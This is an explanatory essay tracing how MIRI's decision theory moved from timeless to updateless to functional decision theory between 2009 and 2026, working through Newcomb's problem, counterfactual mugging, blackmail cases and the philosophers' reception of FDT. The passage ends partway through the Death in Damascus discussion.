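# From Timeless to Functional Decision Theory: how MIRI's theory of rational choice changed, 2009 to 2026

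## What was timeless decision theory meant to solve, and how did it work?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. On the standard account, the agent gives every possible outcome a utility, a number that represents how much it wants that outcome. For each available act, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the act's expected utility. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Most decision theorists accept this, but since about 1970 they have disagreed over which probabilities to use. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is one answer.

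Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable artificial intelligence from doing harm, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky sketched the theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum he had started, and then wrote it up in a manuscript of more than a hundred pages, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010). He argued that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it uses to decide, a computation that any accurate model of the agent also carries out.

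### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle behind the dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the puzzle, a being called the Predictor, which has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The contents of box B can no longer change when the player chooses.

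Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An EDT agent takes only box B, because people who do so turn out to be millionaires. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is expected to cause the best outcome. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice cannot affect whether B is full and the second box adds $1,000 either way. If B is full, the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if B is empty, it gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

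The two rules differ in one term. In the notation below, u(x) is the utility of outcome x and a is an act.

EDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(x) · p(x | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

The first formula uses the probability of x given that the agent does a. The second uses the probability of x if the act is set to a from outside, so that a gives no information about its causes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent using the first formula earns about a million dollars, and an agent using the second earns about a thousand.

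### Solomon's problem

EDT does worse in a second kind of case. Yudkowsky imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. A later study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Gum itself kills the bacteria responsible. The death rates in the second study are these:

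| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

(The two invented studies are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Chewing gum lowers a person's risk of death by between 3 and 10 percentage points, however likely they think they are to have the gene. A CDT agent chews gum, but a simple EDT agent refuses because chewing would be evidence that it has the gene.

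Philosophers call this family of cases Solomon's problem, after a 1978 version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper about King Solomon and another man's wife. A common variant is the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. Yudkowsky's version uses chewing gum instead, because smoking really does cause cancer and people tend to answer such puzzles from what they already know.

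Defenders of EDT reply with the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". An agent who feels an urge to chew gum has already learned the bad news from the urge, so chewing tells it nothing further and it may as well chew. But Eells later extended the defence to agents who cannot observe their own urges, and concluded that an EDT agent would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box and also chews gum.

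### Binding oneself in advance

Gibbard and Harper held that the chewing-gum problem and Newcomb's problem have the same structure, so anyone who chews gum should also take both boxes. Nozick had asked one-boxers to name a difference between them. Yudkowsky found one in precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one would not otherwise choose when the time comes.

Suppose a CDT agent learns of Newcomb's game before the Predictor examines it. An unbreakable resolution to take only B would cause the Predictor to foresee this and fill B. By CDT's own calculation the resolution is worth $999,000, so the agent would pay any smaller sum to be able to make it. The agent would pay nothing for a resolution to abstain from the gum, because abstaining would not change its genes and would raise its risk of an abscess.

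EDT has the same trouble in reverse, in a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Subjects drink one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with a million dollars; the other creates a desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Nine in ten people who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda. An EDT agent picks chocolate because that choice is evidence that it drank the soda that comes with the million. If asked before drinking, however, it would bind itself to vanilla. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who did not know Newcomb's problem. Three of them took one box, and all four ended up choosing vanilla. Neither an EDT agent nor a CDT agent would make both of the choices those three made. Four friends are very weak evidence about human psychology, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, but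 their answers do show that people find this combination natural.

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had a different decision procedure. One objection is that a sufficiently perverse problem can make any agent wish this. Yudkowsky himself gives an example in which a superintelligence threatens to kill a child unless the child's parent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, and by no other method. A parent who could rewrite their own mind to choose this way would do so, but that would not show that their earlier way of thinking was flawed. Gibbard and Harper thought Newcomb's problem was also a case of someone rewarding irrationality.

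Yudkowsky answered by limiting the test to "decision-determined" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent chooses, or will choose, and on nothing else about it. The alphabetical threat fails this condition because the outcome also depends on how the agent chooses. Newcomb's problem passes, because the Predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only B, whatever their reasons. A causal theorist can still insist on a narrower condition, that outcomes may depend only on acts already performed. CDT does as well as any theory could on problems that meet it. The dispute is therefore about whether being predictable is part of an agent's situation or a trick played on it. Yudkowsky argued that it is part of the situation, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller seems likely to pay afterwards. People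 can make such predictions with some success by reading one another's faces.

Yudkowsky also gave an argument that does not depend on a view about fairness. Suppose the Predictor fills box B after the choice in 10% of games and before it in the rest. A CDT agent that does not know which kind of game it is in will take only B, because a one-in-ten chance of causing a million dollars outweighs $1,000, and it will collect the million. If a friend offers to reveal which kind it is, the agent ought to pay the friend to keep quiet, because the likely answer would lead it to take both boxes and earn only $1,000. Paying to avoid information seems to be a defect in a decision rule. Yudkowsky claimed to have shown only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some real ones, not that it is irrational.

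### Adding the computation to the diagram

TDT builds on the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a diagram each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. In Pearl's own example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of these affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The probability of any full state of affairs is then a product with one factor per node:

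p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but not to someone who has just wet it with a bucket. To model the bucket, Pearl deletes the factor for "wet" and sets that node's value directly, which is equivalent to cutting the arrows into it. This is the "do" in the CDT formula.

These diagrams assume the Markov condition, which requires the background influences on different nodes to be independent. Once an observer knows all the common causes of two events, learning about one should then give no further information about the other. Yudkowsky shows that this condition fails for calculations. In his example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines and knows that the answer is either 669186 or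 669168, but has not worked it out. Because the observer knows the machines' full physical state, an ordinary diagram represents the two displays as independent, with a 25% chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second, even though the observer knows the displays will match. To repair the diagram, Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

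The extra node represents the observer's ignorance of a mathematical fact, not an object that physically affects the calculators. Yudkowsky claims only that this ignorance behaves in the diagram as ignorance of a common cause would, and the calculator example makes that claim persuasive.

The second step treats the agent's own decision the same way. Yudkowsky describes Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so an experimenter can copy it exactly. The experimenter copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills box B according to what the copy does. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. Andy and the copy are like the two calculators, so the diagram needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the 8 a.m. choice and another to the copy's choice, which determines the contents of box B.

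A CDT agent in Andy's place cuts the arrows into the 8 a.m. choice and finds that the box stays as it was. A TDT agent makes its cut one level higher, at the node for the computation. It asks what would follow if that output were "one box", then what would follow if it were "two boxes", and returns whichever output has the higher expected utility. The 2009 forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts the rule in a single line, here slightly tidied:

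choose the a that maximises Σ u(o) · P(this computation outputs a □→ o | the rest of the universe)

The box and arrow stand for "if it were the case that …, then …".

Yudkowsky says more than once that one can accept the diagrams without accepting this rule. The diagrams are a claim about sensible betting odds, and an outside observer watching Andy could use them whatever theory Andy followed. The further claim that an agent should choose by setting the upper node rests mainly on the earlier argument about which agents end up better off.

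### What the rule yields

In Newcomb's problem, the output "one box" leads to a full box B and $1,000,000, while "two boxes" leads to an empty box B and $1,000, so TDT takes one box. The LessWrong wiki entry *Timeless decision theory* explains the result the same way, by picturing the Predictor as running a simulation of the player.

A predictor that merely guesses well does not run the same computation as the agent, so it needs a different treatment. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. If the prediction is right nine times in ten, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value as long as the Predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Yudkowsky thought this method somewhat ad hoc, and suspected that Bayesian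 networks, which include causal diagrams, were the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics.

The gum case needs extra assumptions because it contains no predictor and no copies. If everyone followed causal decision theory, everyone would start chewing once the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. So Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene use simple EDT and avoid gum, while people with it use some other procedure and chew. In the timeless diagram, the gene affects the throat and which procedure a person runs, but not what either procedure outputs. If the second procedure's output were "avoid gum", everyone who runs it would avoid gum, the same people would carry the gene, and more of them would fall ill. A TDT agent therefore chews. The thought "if only I abstained, I would probably lack the gene" wrongly assumes that one's own decision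 could change while the decisions of everyone else running the same procedure stayed the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. With one set of payoffs used in the 2009 discussion, both get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because that earns it 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a TDT agent chooses for "all other instantiations and simulations" of its computation, so if its opponent is an exact copy, its choice also determines the copy's. Both players must then make the same move, and the TDT agent cooperates because mutual cooperation earns it 5 and mutual defection only 1.

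Whether a TDT agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on its opponent. According to the long abstract of the 2010 manuscript, TDT agents cooperate only "under certain circumstances". The abstract also promises a review of the dilemma, but none of the manuscript's thirteen sections contains one. The wiki entry lists the one-shot dilemma among TDT's successes without any such condition. This is too generous, because TDT doesn't require an agent to cooperate with a stranger whose choice has no connection to its own.

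### Imagining what cannot happen

A fixed computation on fixed inputs has only one possible output. If Andy's computation returns "one box", then a world in which it returns "two boxes" is as impossible as one in which 678 times 987 is 669168. Yet a TDT agent has to imagine that world to compare the two choices.

Yudkowsky accepts this. He criticises CDT agents for imagining a world in which Andy and the copy choose differently, because Andy can see that this world is contradictory while imagining it. He then concedes that "timeless agents visualize impossible worlds they do not know to be impossible". An agent does not know its own output until it finishes deliberating, so until then it cannot tell which of the imagined worlds contains the contradiction. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, mathematicians were in a similar position when they reasoned about what would follow if it were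 false. Later critics of the approach have strongly questioned whether such suppositions have definite consequences at all.

No experiment can settle the matter, because the three theories differ over what would have followed from acts the agent did not perform. Yudkowsky does claim that TDT has one practical advantage. Its agent can try the other option once, out of curiosity, and get the result it predicted. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem cannot, and it may also misjudge the option it does take. Suppose it has seen a full box in 63 games out of 100 and regards its own choice as independent of the contents. It will then press a third button that takes both boxes and bets $100, at five for one, that box B is full. It will lose the bet, because B is empty for anyone who takes both boxes.

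### What was missing

Section 12 of the manuscript, which covers the decision procedure itself, is barely a page and a half long. Yudkowsky states the rule in words but postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add "significant extra steps" related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best once the agent supposes that it has settled on it. He says that working through a problem like Newcomb's would show why these steps are needed, but that he first wants to justify the core idea from first principles. Section 13 discusses free will and determinism, and the manuscript then ends without giving the formal algorithm. It also doesn't explain how an agent should assign probabilities to the results of computations it has not run. Yudkowsky's answer for the time being is to "ask a human mathematician".

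The closest thing to a formal statement is therefore the line in the previous year's forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which also lists gaps in the theory. The post gives no general method for drawing the diagram when computations depend on one another, correlate imperfectly, or reason about each other without running exact simulations. These cases are ordinary, since all three arise between two people who know each other moderately well.

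Yudkowsky wrote the post in reply to Wei Dai, a programmer and regular contributor to the forum. Dai had asked why he had not said earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of known computations, since this would have saved people a good deal of guessing. Yudkowsky called the post a list of starting ideas. He thought a proper account would take a small book and doubted that writing one was the best use of his time. He also acknowledged that updateless decision theory, which Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, had developed, might already have solved one of TDT's open problems.

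One commenter soon produced a case in which TDT loses. A player submits a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT and can read the submitted source code. Each TDT program is equally likely to face another TDT program or the player's program. If the player submits a CDT program, which will defect, a TDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating (an even chance of 5 or 0) and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program collects 6. A submitted TDT program would have collected only 5. So even a TDT agent should submit a CDT program, which looks like the inconsistency that TDT was supposed to remove.

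Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class of problems he had designed TDT for. The opponents respond to how the submitted program reasons as well as to what it does, so different programs in effect face different payoffs. That is correct by his own definition, but it limits the theory's value, because agents that can inspect one another's reasoning are among those for which a theory of this kind would be most useful. He also conceded that he did not know how TDT agents should bargain. They might, for instance, threaten to defect against anyone who submits a CDT program, and he said it was an open problem which side gets to commit first.

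The manuscript had a mixed reception on the forum. One reader stopped at around page 25, skipped to the section on the procedure, and complained that it had a long, confusing sentence instead of a formula. Another agreed that the manuscript lacked technical rigour but thought prose suited the subject better than symbols. An early copy ended with a notice that the text broke off there. A later, tidier version removed the notice and filled out the bibliography, but it still didn't include an algorithm.

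## What was revised between 2009 and 2017, and why?

Before writing up timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky published a list of problems it could not solve. The most influential was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000.

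An agent that expected many such offers would want to be the kind that pays, because paying gains $499,500 per offer on average. Yudkowsky therefore thought the agent should pay. But a TDT agent first takes account of what it has seen. It knows that the coin landed heads and that it cannot get the million, so paying looks like losing $1,000 for nothing. Yudkowsky could explain informally why an agent should decide as if it did not know the result, but he had no general procedure for deciding that way.

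His other problems involved several agents at once. The economist Robin Hanson had asked him how ten selfish agents would divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them can agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each, which leaves everyone in the new majority better off. Some other majority can always improve on the latest deal, so no division is stable. Yudkowsky also had no method for cases where each player's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own. TDT worked only where the other party simply responded to the agent's choice, or where the two were in symmetrical positions.

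### Deciding without updating

Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives the answer Yudkowsky wanted in counterfactual mugging. Wei Dai set it out in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. Dai said he wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon.

Dai describes the agent as a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The world is another program that runs S at certain points, and may also run other programs that are logically bound to match S, such as a predictor's model of it. An agent that is unsure which world it is in works with a list of candidate programs. For each possible Y, it estimates how all of these would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y that maximises

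Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

Here E₁ is a complete history of how the first program runs, E₂ is a history of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability of those histories if S returns Y, and U is their utility. The agent learns from the input which call to S it is answering, but it does not discard the worlds in which S would have received some other input.

Dai's version of counterfactual mugging uses smaller sums. The agent starts with $100. On heads, it loses $100 if it pays. On tails, it gains $10,000 if Omega predicts that it would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the results are these:

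| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on the coin looks only at the "heads" column and refuses to pay, because keeping $100 is better than having nothing. A UDT agent compares the averages and pays, even though it has seen the coin. Paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile even with an imperfect predictor, as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

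A UDT agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white, and before each draw the agent gives the probability that the ball will be red. It scores more for accurate probabilities, so it does best by answering 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, as an updating agent would. The two methods agree here because an answer given after one series of draws has no effect on the score after a different series. They differ in counterfactual mugging because what the agent would do on heads affects its balance on tails.

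Dai left two parts of the theory unfinished. He did not know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" that would supply P_Y, without explaining how it would work.

### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a mistake in his own theory. He had assumed that an agent that picks the best output for the input it receives would also follow the best policy, a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In his counterexample, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

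Suppose copy 1 thinks that if it chose A, copy 2 would too. By symmetry, if it chose B, copy 2 would choose B, so both options are worth nothing. Suppose instead copy 1 thinks copy 2 would do the opposite of whatever it did. Both options are then worth $10, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

In Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent first ignores its number and compares the four possible policies: A for both numbers, B for both, A for 1 and B for 2, or B for 1 and A for 2. The last two are equally good. Because the copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way. Each copy then looks up the action for its own number.

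The same mistake can lead an agent to choose a plainly worse option. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an experimenter shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates the agent seeing the opposite result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to take $20 whatever the coin shows. But an agent that treats the simulation's choice as independent of its own will take $10 whenever it thinks the simulation is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

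One reader objected that the original UDT could solve the problem of the numbered copies if its mathematical intuition was right. That is true, but the solution then depends entirely on a component that Dai had not specified. Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault. He also concluded that reasoning about logical connections might never be enough to secure a fair outcome between agents with different programs and preferences, since it could not even guarantee that an agent would coordinate with its own copy.

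### Functional decision theory

By about 2016 Yudkowsky was calling the whole family "logical decision theories". In the *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished draft for the online encyclopaedia Arbital, he treated TDT as a useful special case. There was still no general method for drawing TDT's diagrams, and it was unclear whether they could represent anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places.

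In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the approach its fullest formal statement. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the name comes from the idea that an agent carries out a deterministic function from its goals and observations to its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares had cut the paper heavily after several rounds of comments from philosophers, and some of the removed material became a separate paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus".

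The central concept is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are related in this way if they compute the same function. Ordinary causation is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

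Functional decision theory (FDT) applies this relation to the agent's own choice:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- x is what the agent has observed, and a is an action open to it.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the condition after the bar.
- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers the results of computations as well as physical events.
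- G is a graph that shows which variables depend on which, and includes logical dependence as well as causal.
- "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a variable from outside, here applied to G.
- "argmax over a" selects the action for which the expected value is highest.

FDT(P, G, x) appears on the left as the action the agent takes, and inside the brackets as a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its own decision function. The agent can use this variable without knowing its value. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that a program can contain an accurate description of itself without circularity.

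The corresponding rule for CDT is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The CDT and FDT rules differ in two ways. A CDT agent sets the variable for its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for its function's output. A CDT agent also updates its beliefs on the observation x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to select which variable to set. For example, one variable stands for the FDT agent's output on seeing a full box, and another for its output on seeing an empty one.

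In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy. They leave it out because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, none of which they discuss. Dai's numbered copies are such a problem. If G has no arrow between the output for number 1 and the output for number 2, and each copy thinks the other equally likely to choose A or B, the printed formula ranks A and B equally. Both copies may then choose A and get nothing. The formula in Yudkowsky's Arbital draft avoids this because it uses policies.

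### When the agent can see the money

Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem shows the effect of the change in handling observations. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to take B alone after seeing that it is full. CDT and EDT agents who see that box B is full take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor expects this, so these agents almost always find box B empty.

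An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output its decision function could give on seeing that box B is full. If the output is "one box", there is a 99% chance that B is full and the agent collects $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that B is empty and it takes both boxes for $1,000. The expected value is $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", there is a 99% chance that B is empty and the agent gets $1,000, and a 1% chance that B is full and it gets $1,001,000. The expected value is $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B and leaves behind $1,000 that it can see.

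The result depends entirely on the agent not updating on what it observes. The expression printed for this step also conditions on the agent having observed a full box, but the general formula and the paper's arithmetic do not. If the agent did condition on seeing the full box, two-boxing would win by $1,001,000 to $1,000,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take the agent to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent knows that it would not pay once it was safe, so it cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves. An FDT agent pays and is rescued. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people think one should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They attribute this to framing, or to the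 feeling that one owes something to a person who saved one's life.

They also offer three arguments for taking only one transparent box. First, CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had warning. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the contents, although a rational agent should never expect information to hurt it. Third, FDT agents end up with more money. They say the first two arguments get their force from the third.

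Yudkowsky had said in 2009 that TDT could already handle the hitchhiker, which is surprising because a TDT agent takes into account that it has reached the city. The likely explanation is that reaching the city is an effect of the agent's computation, so changing the output in the diagram also changes whether the agent gets there. The coin in counterfactual mugging is not an effect of the agent's computation, so a TDT agent holds it fixed at heads. The FDT formula does not condition on either observation, and an agent using it would pay in both cases. However, counterfactual mugging is not among the paper's nine numbered dilemmas.

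### Refusing blackmail

In 2015, Soares and Benja Fallenstein described a problem called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish information costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent would refuse, because it reasons that paying when blackmailed would cost it $1,000, while refusing would mean that she never blackmails it.

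Suppose the blackmailer sometimes expects payment from an agent that would refuse. If this happens with probability e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while paying still costs $1,000, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900, so the agent refuses, even after it receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it is about to lose the million. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so the agent pays. (The paper gives this figure as 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110.) Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such conclusions are "odd". They answer that an agent should compare whole universes in which its function gives different outputs, even if this means imagining that a letter it is holding never arrived.

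Their main argument against EDT now uses another kind of blackmail instead of the smoking lesion. They call the smoking lesion "badly confused" because, as with the chewing gum, the correlation disappears if everyone follows the same theory. In the new case, a homeowner may have termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends the owner a letter only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. An EDT agent pays, because payment would prove that there are no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help, since the agent pays even if it knows its own mind perfectly. An FDT agent refuses, because its output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites, and a policy of paying would cost it $1,000 whenever the house had none.

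### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT across "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) offers no precise definition of fairness, and it gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent can never escape it and a CDT agent might. The paper describes this as intuitively unfair, but leaves open how to turn it into an equivalent test for other theories.

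The class resembles the "decision-determined" problems to which Yudkowsky had limited TDT, but in the Arbital draft he defines it more broadly, to include problems that depend on how the agent is disposed to act in any situation. Counterfactual mugging requires the broader definition, because what happens on tails depends on a choice that the agent would have faced only on heads.

### What stayed and what remained open

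FDT keeps TDT's main step, in which the agent sets a node for its own computation and follows the consequences through a graph, and the main argument for it, that such agents end up better off. The new treatment of observations and the preference for policies had both appeared earlier in Dai's work. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post and the TDT manuscript among several ideas "reminiscent of FDT", but they do not say why they replaced TDT. One reason was probably that the new treatment of observations gives the answer in counterfactual mugging that Yudkowsky could not derive in 2009, but this is an inference.

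FDT differs from Dai's UDT in how it works out the consequences of a choice. UDT is closer to EDT, because it asks what would be likely given that the agent's program returned a certain output. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, said that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and is waiting for an account based on conditional probability. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a version in a footnote, but nobody had defined conditional probabilities that work when the condition is a logically false sentence.

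Bargaining also remained unsolved. There was progress on players whose choices depend on each other's, at least where both are programs that can read each other's code. If each cooperates when it can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem in mathematical logic implies that they both cooperate. But the Arbital draft still lists fair division and resistance to threats as open problems. For splitting $10, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent that thinks $5 is fair should accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, though he had no derivation of what counts as fair. The other side then gets slightly less on average than the $5 it would get by offering an even split, so it has no reason to make low offers.

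Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's beliefs as if a given logical sentence were true. They cannot define this operator, so they require the graph G as an input instead. Judea Pearl had shown how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one had shown how to infer logical dependence, and they were unsure whether his framework could be extended to it. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

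They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Like Yudkowsky in 2010, they point to mathematicians' reasoning about unproved conjectures. They also show that an agent cannot avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. The predictor models the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function giving an output it does not give.

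But without a method for constructing G, the formula determines less than it appears to. An agent takes one box if its graph has an arrow from its function to the prediction, and two if it doesn't. In the paper's examples, the problem description specifies who is predicting whom, which is enough to draw the arrows. The theory doesn't specify which arrows to draw between people who merely think somewhat alike.

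*Operationalizing FDT*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, proposes deriving the arrows from the agent's probabilities for logical facts, by checking which facts become independent once others are known. This method works only for facts the agent does not yet know, so the agent would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance. It would also have to "forget" any observation that depends on its own output, or it would refuse to pay the driver after reaching the city. One step of the procedure still relies on intuition. The resulting agent refuses to pay in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, unless it has separately committed to paying.

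## How have philosophers judged functional decision theory?

Academic philosophers have mostly been unenthusiastic about FDT. A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*. One of the referees, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says that he recommended major revisions, but that the paper had already gone through one round and the editors turned it down. He thought it made a significant point, but found it unclear, mistaken in places about the rival theories, and lacking any discussion of earlier proposals that start from the same puzzles, such as David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. He believes the editors had not rejected the paper on the grounds that Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

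A companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did better. Soares and Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, presented the theory at a conference (Soares and Levinstein 2017), and the *Journal of Philosophy* published their paper three years later (Levinstein and Soares 2020). In the conference abstract, they called the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal" and warned that a full statement of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals, but the published abstract omits both the word "fatal" and the warning.

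### Death in Damascus

The paper builds on a problem from Gibbard and Harper. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000 and will die if he and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where the man would go, and Death's predictions are never wrong.

A CDT agent has trouble deciding. If it is 90% confident that it will stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But the more it leans towards fleeing, the more likely it thinks Death is to be in Aleppo. On the philosopher James Joyce's version of CDT, the agent keeps adjusting until it is indifferent, which happens when it is 50.05% confident of staying. Soares and Levinstein assume that it then in effect tosses a coin, so almost half the time it pays a dollar to flee and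 dies in Aleppo. An FDT agent expects Death's prediction to match whatever its own decision function outputs, so it stays in Damascus, where it still dies but saves the dollar.

Joyce himself holds that the agent may do either, so a causal theorist can resist this result. Soares and Levinstein therefore add a third option, which is to pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is still worth $1,000, but anyone who dies on Olympus gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. The net payoffs are these:

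| The agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

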